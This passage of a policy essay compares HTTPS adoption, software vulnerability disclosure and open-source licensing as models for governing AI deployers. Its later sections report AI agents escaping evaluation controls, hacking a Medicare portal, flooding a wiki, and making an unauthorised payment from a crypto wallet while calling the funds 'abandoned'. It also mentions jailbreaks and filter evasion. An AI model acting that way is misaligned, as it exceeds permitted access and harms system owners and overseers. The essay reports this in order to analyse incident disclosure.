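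A software firm that uses a coding assistant is a deployer, and for such a firm, testing before use means scanning the code the assistant writes before releasing it. The firm's customers can't see whether it does this, just as patients can't see whether a hospital tested its triage tool. The company that makes the assistant can do more to spread safe practices. If it trains the model to write parameterized queries unless told otherwise, thousands of firms get the safer practice at once, including those whose programmers have never heard of SQL injection.

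## Web encryption: adoption driven by browsers and free certificates

Browsers and websites exchange pages through a protocol called HTTP, which sends everything as readable text. A stranger on the same café wifi, or anywhere else along the route, can read and change the text. HTTPS is the encrypted version. Its share of page loads grew from a minority in 2014 to the great majority by about 2020, although the switch depended on millions of scattered site operators, most of whom knew little about security. In that respect, these operators resemble AI deployers more closely than professional programmers do.

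### What HTTPS protects, and who paid for it

HTTPS prevents outsiders from reading or altering traffic and lets visitors know which server they have reached, according to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* by Felt, Barnes and colleagues. To identify the server, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the domain name in the address bar. Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust. A certificate isn't evidence that the owner is honest, and a fraudster can get one for a fraudulent site.

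Until 2015 most operators had to buy their certificates. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues put the average price that year at $178 for one domain for one year, across the five largest authorities. The operator also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain and configure the server. Installation alone often took an administrator over an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. About 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them. Browsers warned users about expired certificates but not about sites that had never had one, so an operator who let a certificate lapse looked worse than one who had never installed one.

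Encrypting a website mostly benefited its visitors. Banks and online shops had a reason to pay for a certificate, but a bakery that only posted its opening hours had almost none, because it lost nothing when a stranger read them. If an internet provider inserted adverts into the bakery's unencrypted page, or somebody inserted malicious code, the visitor suffered and might never find out why.

### How browsers and a nonprofit changed the bargain

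Many sites that had HTTPS used it for only part of a visit. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short text that the browser sends back with every request to identify the user. Anyone who copies a cookie sent unencrypted can use the account. Butler (2010), in *Firesheep, a day later*, dates tools and papers on this attack to 2004 or earlier. On 24 October 2010, Butler and Ian Gallagher unveiled Firesheep, a browser add-on that could hijack accounts on Facebook and similar sites (Prince (2010), in *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). Their slides described the problem as "known and ignored by companies for years" (Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*).

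The demonstration embarrassed companies with reputations to lose, but large sites still moved at very different speeds. Felt and colleagues cite Gmail's switch to HTTPS by default in January 2010, before Firesheep, and the switches announced by Twitter in February 2012 and *The New York Times* in January 2017. Small businesses, such as bakeries, did not face the same public pressure.

In August 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) called this a "very lightweight" signal that affected fewer than 1% of searches, but said Google might strengthen it.

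The larger change came from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It grew out of two similar projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, and the other at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The two groups merged in 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run it. Let's Encrypt's certificates are free, and software on the site's server requests, installs and renews them automatically. They last only 90 days, so hardly anyone would want to renew them by hand. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and in January 2019 its valid certificates covered 155 million domain names, a cost of roughly two cents a name, excluding donated services.

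Before Let's Encrypt, a firm called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to cancel them and left operators to do more of the work. Another earlier system, DANE, would have let site operators vouch for their own sites through the internet's directory of domain names. No major browser supported DANE, so site operators had no reason to adopt it, and because no sites used it, browser makers had no reason to support it. This was the start-up problem that Macy and Evtushenko describe. Let's Encrypt avoided it because IdenTrust, an authority that major browsers already trusted, vouched for its certificates, so they immediately worked in nearly every browser.

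Many website operators did not have to decide to encrypt their sites, or even know what a certificate is. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and the website builder Wix turned on HTTPS for all its users.

Meanwhile, browser makers made unencrypted sites less useful and warned users about them. They limited some new features to HTTPS sites, including tools that let a site work offline. In April 2016, Chrome stopped giving unencrypted sites a visitor's location. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people before they typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to every HTTP page in July 2018.

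*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) says that people overlook a label marking a site as insecure, and that the label appears only after the connection has already exposed their data. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default required the user's permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS, though it doesn't repeat the warning for insecure sites the user visits regularly.

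### The adoption curve

The longest records of HTTPS adoption come from browsers. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) uses Firefox data, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) uses Chrome data. EFF (2017) gives figures for the start and end of 2017, a year of rapid change.

| Period | Share over HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | under 30% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
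| 2015 | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| February 2017 | about half | EFF |
| End of 2017 | 66% | EFF |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| End of 2024 | over 80% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |

The ranges mostly reflect differences between operating systems. Firefox's long-running count understates HTTPS, so the apparent decline in the last two rows may not be real. Using a newer method and data from over 140 million users, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found in early 2025 that 90.4% of page loads began encrypted and that upgrades secured another 1.7%. A further 5.5% went to local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which ordinary certificates aren't available. Excluding these local loads, the encrypted share is 92.1 / 94.5, or about 97.5%, which is close to Chrome's figures for public sites.

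Page-load figures mostly reflect HTTPS use on popular sites, and small sites barely affect them. In February 2017, 44% of 100 leading sites outside Google used HTTPS by default, compared with 10% of a list of about a million sites. Felt and colleagues expected the leading sites to finish switching within eighteen months, partly because the laggards would feel pressure to meet a changing industry standard. They expected small sites to need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough. Let's Encrypt, which was just over a year old in February 2017, had become the certificate authority for 60.7% of all websites by January 2026, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026).

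HTTPS adoption has been uneven across countries. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 98.0% of page loads used HTTPS in Denmark, but only 55.2% in Myanmar and 51.2% in Sudan.

### Which terms of the condition moved

The compliance condition, b + v·r + p·s ≥ c, helps separate the effects of cheap certificates and browser warnings. Suppose the bakery pays $178 for a certificate and values the work at $72 a year, so c is 250. (All figures except the certificate price are invented.) A slightly better search ranking is worth 20, which is b. One customer in a hundred notices whether the site is encrypted, and 1,000 in reputation is at stake, so v·r is 10. The total of 30 is far below the cost. If Let's Encrypt cuts the cost to perhaps 10, the bakery encrypts its site even without a browser warning.

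The hairdresser next door uses old booking software that breaks under HTTPS and would cost 250 a year to replace. Free certificates don't reduce that cost. But if a "Not secure" label raises v from 0.01 to 0.3, v·r becomes 300, which exceeds the cost, and the hairdresser replaces the software. On this reading, low cost should lead most sites to adopt HTTPS, and visibility should lead some of the difficult ones to adopt it too.

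The timing roughly fits the view that browsers and free certificates drove adoption. About two thirds of page loads were already encrypted before Chrome labelled every HTTP page "not secure", so the full label can't have caused the growth up to then. Anticipation of it may have caused some, because Google had announced its plans in September 2016. Aas and colleagues also followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular. The share with no encryption fell from 44% in September 2015 to 14% in January 2019, while Let's Encrypt's share rose from zero to 21%. Three quarters of the sites in this group that used Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS from another authority, so not all of that rise was new encryption.

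No study cited here separates the effects of free certificates, search rankings, features reserved for encrypted sites, and warnings. All four arrived within about four years and affected the whole web, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Kerschbaumer and colleagues credit the combination without saying how much each contributed.

Some of the remaining unencrypted sites are easier cases than the hairdresser. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that for many of them, the switch was not especially hard but had not received attention. A sanction can work on such firms by drawing their attention to the problem.

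### Norms, companies and governments

Norms contributed to the adoption of encryption, mainly among leading sites. Felt and colleagues attribute those sites' progress to public demand as well as to the browser features reserved for encrypted sites, and Google published a regular report on which of 100 large sites used encryption. There is much less sign of a norm, in Bicchieri's sense, among small operators. A bakery whose hosting company switches on HTTPS isn't responding to what other bakeries do or expect. Visitors didn't insist on encryption either. Only about two million Firefox users ever turned on a strict mode that warns before unencrypted pages, and about a third of them turned it off again.

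Security engineers at browser makers, universities and nonprofits did share a strong norm, and they could build their standards into products that everyone else used. Encryption spread from the bottom up in that no legislature ordered it, but for most site operators it was a top-down change.

That power is still growing. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Affected sites have just over three months to get new certificates before visitors see a full-page warning. Unlike the card networks, which rely on periodic assessments, Chrome checks every connection. Google's interests also happened to fit the public's, because it sells advertising on the web and encryption stops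 internet providers from inserting their own adverts. A gatekeeper with different interests could use the same power badly.

Even Google had to wait until most sites used encryption before it was practical to impose a harsher sanction, a screen asking users for permission to open an unencrypted site. In 2015 the screen would have interrupted people constantly, and they would probably have learned to click through it or changed browsers. By 2025 cheap certificates had made encryption common enough that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week when Google tested the screen.

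Governments acted mainly on their own sites. In June 2015, a White House memorandum required HTTPS on US federal websites. 18F (2017), a government technology team, reported that encrypted sites had gone from a clear minority to a clear majority of executive branch domains and that the government was now outpacing the private sector. The mandate evidently worked quickly, but the White House was instructing its own agencies, which is much easier than policing millions of private sites.

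### Who could play the browser's part for AI

Three kinds of company hold a position over AI deployers that is somewhat like a browser maker's. A developer that serves its model over the internet handles every request and can cut a customer off. A cloud platform controls the machines on which many AI systems run, and an app store can reject an app. Together they could check parts of all five practices:

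| Practice | What a gatekeeper could check | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | A developer could require test results before giving full access | Whether the test cases resemble the hospital's patients |
| Telling people | An app store could look for a notice in the app | What staff tell patients at the front desk |
| Limiting agents | A developer or cloud platform could block some actions until a person approves them | Whether that person reads the request |
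| Keeping logs | A cloud platform could record inputs and outputs by default | What staff did with the output |
| Reporting incidents | A developer could make reporting a condition of use | Harm that nobody reports |

The items in the right-hand column are harder to check. Chrome can quickly find out whether a site supports HTTPS by trying to connect, without revealing anything private. To judge whether a triage tool works on a ward, a developer would need patients' records and treatment outcomes, which a hospital has good reasons not to share. If the hospital sent a summary instead, the developer would have to trust that it was accurate.

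A browser also warns the visitor before any harm occurs. A patient has no such product between herself and the hospital's triage tool, so a developer that discovered careless use could punish the hospital but usually couldn't warn her.

Commercial incentives differ too. A browser maker doesn't depend on the bakery for revenue and loses little by flagging its site. A developer that suspends a careless hospital loses a paying customer, perhaps to a less demanding rival. The hospital could also download a model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. The bakery can't avoid the browser's warning by switching browsers, because its visitors choose which one to use.

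Automation would carry over to AI more easily than enforcement. Felt and colleagues recommended working through companies that could upgrade many small sites at once, and a software firm that sells one triage tool to 300 hospitals has similar reach. It could ship the tool with logging switched on, a notice for patients and an approval step before any agent acts. It could also supply a testing kit, but each hospital would still have to run it on its own records and decide what error rate to accept.

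## Vulnerability disclosure: from software bugs to AI flaws

Most security flaws are harder to spot than a website's lack of encryption, which Chrome can detect in a moment. The people who find them are often outsiders whom the software's maker never invited to look. By custom, the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a name that has largely replaced "responsible disclosure". Individuals without the help of a browser maker or card network have used it to push very large companies into fixing flaws.

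### From silence to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to the vendors that made the software. In its early years CERT/CC generally published nothing until the vendor had a fix, so a vendor that never wrote one faced no publicity, and researchers complained that their reports disappeared. From 1993 many researchers posted flaws to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, often with working attack code. This practice, which they called full disclosure, got vendors' attention but also gave the same information to attackers who read the list.

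Some vendors took or threatened legal action. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SnoSoft under US copyright law after a member published attack code for HP's Tru64 operating system, but the company backed down within days. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn from repeating a conference talk about flaws in its routers. Microsoft tried persuasion instead, and in 2001 its security manager Scott Culp published an essay that called full disclosure "information anarchy".

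Two compromises date from 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy, who had written one of the first public accounts of SQL injection, drew up a policy that anyone could send with a report. Its second version gave the vendor five working days to reply. Whoever reported the flaw would publish if the vendor stayed silent, but would work with the vendor on timing if it replied and kept in touch. In October CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

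Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to turn the custom into a written standard. They observed that disclosure had divided people for years and that many vendors and researchers followed unwritten guidelines. In February 2002 they submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. McWilliams (2002) reported that they withdrew it a month later because IETF members thought it unsuitable for the organization "since it does not deal with technical protocols". Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, thought the document's future looked increasingly uncertain. An international standard on disclosure appeared in 2014, after many large software companies had followed the practice for years.

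Google gave the custom a much stronger enforcer that same year when it set up Project Zero, a salaried team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gives every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer for the sake of a rule. Google kept the 90-day deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way. Since 2021 it has also held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix, to give users time to install it.

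Companies also began to pay for reports. Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty in 1995, and Google and Facebook started theirs in 2010 and 2011. A bounty gives the finder a lawful alternative to selling the flaw to attackers. It can also weaken the norm, because many programmes forbid researchers to publish without the company's consent, and researchers who accept those terms can no longer set a deadline for publication.

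### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher tests a booking program that a software company sells to clinics. She types a quotation mark into the surname box, gets a database error and realises that the program is vulnerable to SQL injection.

1. On day 0 she writes to the company's security address. She explains how to reproduce the flaw and says she will publish on day 90.
2. On day 3 an engineer reproduces it. The company obtains a number for it in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everybody can refer to the same flaw.
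3. Over the next weeks the engineers rewrite the unsafe query, look for others like it and test the result.
4. On day 70 the company releases the fix, with a notice that credits the researcher. The clinics start to install it.
5. On day 100 she publishes the details, and other companies check their own programs for the same mistake.

If the company ignores her, she publishes on day 90 anyway. Clinics learn that their patients' records are exposed, and so do attackers.

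The compliance condition shows why the company is unlikely to let this happen. In an invented example, the fix costs 40,000 and saves the company 10,000 in future trouble. If customers learned of an unrepaired flaw, the company would lose 200,000 in business. With a one in twenty chance that they find out by themselves, v·r is 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000. Fixing the flaw is then worth 20,000 to the company, half of what it costs, so the company waits. A researcher with a firm deadline changes only v, raising it to perhaps 0.95. That makes v·r 190,000 and the total 200,000, five times the cost of the fix.

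A security researcher's threat to publish is believable because she wants to carry it out. Posner and Rasmusen's costly sanctions need a willing punisher, and she has good reason to be one, since publication can bring her a reputation, speaking invitations and possibly a job. But the punishment also falls on the clinics and their patients, who did nothing wrong. A fixed deadline for every vendor helps, because vendors that expect to negotiate have less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

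In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modeled how long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The vendor chooses when to release the fix, and a planner sets the deadline. The vendor typically releases the fix later than would be best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm. The planner can get an earlier fix by setting a shorter deadline, which in the model does not always make the fix worse.

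### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known test is by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated that making a flaw public made a vendor that hadn't yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

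If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing the fix on any day, half of all fixes take longer than about 69 days. If the daily chance is 2.5 times as high, half take longer than about 27 days. These daily chances are invented, but they show the effect is large.

Researchers did not choose at random which flaws to publish. They may have published sooner when attacks had already begun, and attacks would hurry a vendor anyway. The study also compares public flaws with undisclosed ones, but a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before publication. If a vendor rushes out a fix on day 44 because CERT/CC will publish on day 45, the data show a fix made without publicity, so the study's estimate of publicity's effect may be too low.

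Project Zero's own record is better evidence on deadlines. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 346 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors fixed 294 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 34 in the grace period, and missed both limits for only 18. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. No comparable group of vendors received equally good reports without a deadline, so some of the improvement may come from better engineering. Most of these vendors were also large companies with security teams and well-known names to protect, and the maker of a booking program for clinics might have neither.

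### Where the law came in

A researcher who fears prosecution may not report a flaw, and then the disclosure deadline never starts. The norm therefore depended partly on legal changes, mostly ones that limited how existing laws applied to researchers. In 2015 the US Copyright Office exempted good-faith security research from one part of copyright law, and it later widened the exemption. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge such research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. Good faith means, roughly, that the researcher aims to find or fix a flaw and that the test avoids harm to others. The Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

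Governments also ordered their own agencies to take part. In September 2020 CISA gave civilian federal agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy that explained how outsiders could report flaws and committed the agency not to pursue legal action against people who followed it in good faith. The policy was mandatory for agencies, while the later Secure by Design pledge asked software companies to adopt a similar one voluntarily.

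The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents of their own on a similar timetable. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. To sell these products in the EU from December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, a practice that researchers worked out on mailing lists.

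These duties cover cases that the norm could not, because the researcher's deadline only applies to flaws that a researcher has found. If a vendor notices from its own logs that attackers have broken into a customer's system, no outsider knows, so nobody can threaten to publish. The Act still leaves to custom the flaws that a researcher reports and nobody has exploited, since these do not trigger the 24-hour warning.

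Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts objected that it would tell many government bodies about unfixed flaws, and that spies might use this information or criminals might steal it. Authorities can now delay passing on a report in some circumstances, and three months of operation is too short to judge the risk. The Act also has gaps that matter for AI. It excludes most services that customers reach only through a website, and many triage tools, because medical devices have their own EU law.

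### More bugs than people can handle

Disclosure depends on someone reading the reports. For open-source software, that person is a maintainer, often a volunteer. In 2025, many maintainers received floods of plausible but worthless AI-generated reports. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced an end to its bug bounty, partly to remove the incentive to send such reports.

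*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes a marked rise in the quality of reports a few months into the year. But a dozen people with the same tools may now find the same genuine flaw at around the same time, and a maintainer has to read all twelve reports to see that they match. AI tools also tend to overstate how serious a flaw is, because they lack information about how the software is set up. Aniszczyk and colleagues advise projects to ask each finder for a private demonstration and, where possible, a proposed fix. They also think AI could help sort the duplicates, if maintainers had access to the tools and time to learn them.

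Duplicates also undermine the reasoning behind a long deadline. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if few other people are likely to find it in that time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that others publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a private collection within a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%. Suppose instead that AI tools lead somebody new to a flaw every 30 days on average. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then 1 − e^(−90/30), or about 95%. The deadline should then be far shorter, but maintainers would want a longer one because they would have more reports to work through.

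Deployers also face this pressure. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October 2026 after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter was already slow compared with human attackers.

### What is different about an AI flaw

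The existing disclosure custom works for ordinary bugs in AI systems, and it has also worked for some flaws peculiar to AI. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually produced passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. But this case was simple because one company was responsible and nobody could defend the result.

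Other AI flaws are difficult even to define. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Software that lets a stranger download a table of patients is clearly flawed. But if a triage tool ranks 80-year-olds with chest pain slightly lower than 50-year-olds with the same symptoms, the lower ranking might be a dangerous bias or a correct reading of the evidence, and the hospital may have no written policy to compare it with.

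An AI flaw can also take far more work to reproduce. The SQL injection succeeds every time, whereas a triage tool that combines a language model with patient notes might go wrong in only 2% of attempts, because the model's answers vary. An engineer who tries the reported case 20 times has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of seeing no failure, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She must also test the right system. Longpre and colleagues note that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms, however, collect only the model's name.

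People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know who to report it to. If a hospital's triage tool fails, for example, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the tool or the hospital that gave it to an understaffed night shift. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes testers for concentrating on the model and overlooking how it interacts with its users and surroundings, which is where a deployer's mistakes would show. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, work on models from several developers, and a finder who wants to alert them all has to contact each one.

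Flaws in AI models can be harder to fix than software bugs. The booking company's engineers rewrote one query and could show that the attack no longer worked. An AI developer may have to retrain a model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere, or add a filter that a reworded prompt gets past. Unlike the booking company, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can deliver a repair to every customer at once. But if people have downloaded the model, nobody can make them replace it, and a published flaw may stay usable for years. A disclosure deadline puts pressure only on developers who can do something about the flaw in time.

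### Where to send a report

In June 2026 Longpre and colleagues published a comparison of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and public incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that these systems existed, or which one suited a given flaw. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which a nurse reporting a flaw in her own hospital's software might want. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

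Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers published reports after receiving them or shared them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This is a weakness in the norm, because other developers may never check for the same flaw, as they would in the last step of an ordinary disclosure. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

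FLARE-AI is a free form for reporting AI flaws, and anyone can reuse its code. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even holding it as evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. The finder can then download the report or send it in a machine-readable format to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

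The form accepts near misses as well as harm, so a hospital could use it to report the misranked heart attack that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out, and other hospitals might hear of it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured how the form affects the number of people who report or the speed of responses, so we don't know whether hospitals will use it. The form reduces c, the cost of reporting in the compliance condition, but it does not make a developer act on the reports it receives.

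### Safe harbours for outside testers

An AI developer can shut out testers more easily than an ordinary software company can. Testers can examine a copy of ordinary software on their own computers, but they need an account to test a hosted model. To find out whether the model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, which looks like misuse and may break the terms of service. They need a safe harbour, a promise that they will not be sued, prosecuted or banned for testing in good faith.

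Longpre and a larger group argued for such promises in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that a developer's own staff cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that outsiders bring independence and knowledge of other fields. They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The paper is an argument by experts in security, law and machine learning and includes no experiment, so it can't show how many more flaws outsiders would find.

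Protection for people who test AI systems is still uneven. Company promises grew out of bug bounties and are firmest for security research, while people who test for bias or dangerous advice often have to work out whether the promises cover them. The Justice Department's 2022 policy is also limited to security flaws. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would cover tests of AI for bias and other harmful output. The Office declined, largely because the obstacles they described, such as account bans, did not come from the part of copyright law that it can waive. Developers could remove those obstacles by changing their terms, but they can't waive criminal law, so testers who check whether an image model will produce abuse material need a legislature to protect them.

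Even a generous safe harbour offered by a developer would not cover most deployers. An outsider can question a bank's public chatbot but cannot test a triage tool that runs inside a hospital. The hospital's staff could test it, but the hospital decides whether they have anywhere to report what they find. To adopt vulnerability disclosure, a deployer would need to provide an address for reports and promise not to punish the people who use it.

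### OpenAI's incident reports

AI agents have also raised the question of how a company should handle disclosure when its own system misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had both developed and deployed these agents.

OpenAI was less open about another case. On 4 September a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had written on a German programmers' wiki, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure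 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters account relayed in Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode did not clearly count as either. The code had not prompted OpenAI to respond publicly, but the outsiders' report did so within a day.

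On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six more cases. Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident. OpenAI will report simple cases publicly within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, with more time for complex cases that involve third parties (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who think managers have wrongly kept a case quiet can appeal to senior leadership. No outsider enforces these commitments. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the step was voluntary because no industry-wide standard existed.

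OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and the company had found or disclosed them months later. The reports include details that no regulator had demanded. In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a task. The model questioned whether it had permission, went ahead because the wallet's details were public, and later reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Other developers can learn from such details. A case from 6 October was public within ten days, so disclosure of new incidents may be getting faster, but one case is too few to establish a trend.

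### The Medicare portal

The harder test of the norm is what OpenAI told the people its agents had affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline from documents that the Australian government released in November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into a Medicare statistics portal and takes public and non-public data | 0 |
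| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability", explained how a model had made the server carry out instructions, and offered evidence and a briefing. OpenAI's review had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. The email was quite good as a vulnerability report, but OpenAI wrote as if it were a researcher who had only noticed a flaw, when its own agent had already used the flaw to break in. Coordinated disclosure gives the finder some say over timing because the finder has done no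 harm and the maker needs time for a fix. Neither reason justifies waiting to tell a system's owner that somebody has broken into it.

Services Australia shares some of the blame for what followed. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A better reporting channel would have saved some of that time, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

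None of the pressures that make disclosure effective with software companies was present. No outside researcher knew about the breach, so nobody could set a deadline, and the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. Outsiders caught the other episode through the wiki's public edit history. In the compliance condition, v was close to zero until OpenAI chose to raise it. OpenAI looked for such cases and reported this one, which suggests that conscience, or the fear of being found out later, had some influence. It apologised in September for the breach and for its slow response.

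Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Developers of the most advanced models would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developers' intentions, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. They would also have to allow independent checks of their models. It is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law. A government-commissioned review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed, according to Information Age.

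The design of these duties will matter because a company can report only what it finds. A penalty for the incident itself gives a company a reason not to search its old logs. A penalty for late notice partly avoids this problem, but its effect depends on when the deadline starts to run. Under a 24-hour rule like Europe's, counted from 12 August, Canberra would have learned of the breach four weeks sooner. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have identified the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run.

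## Open-source licences: a community norm backed by copyright

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and with a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Like security researchers, programmers who give their software away can threaten a company with publicity, but they can also threaten it with a lawsuit, because copyright lets them attach conditions to the software. Programmers and their lawyers wrote these licences, rather than legislatures, and makers of phones, televisions and routers have had to learn to follow them.

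### How a licence binds a company

A programmer owns the copyright in her program as soon as she writes it, and anyone who copies or distributes it without permission infringes that copyright. A licence is permission, and it can come with conditions. A company that ignores those conditions is copying without permission, and she can sue. The company gains little by arguing that the licence is void, since without the licence it had no right to copy the program. A website's robots.txt file, by contrast, is only a request that web crawlers stay away from some pages.

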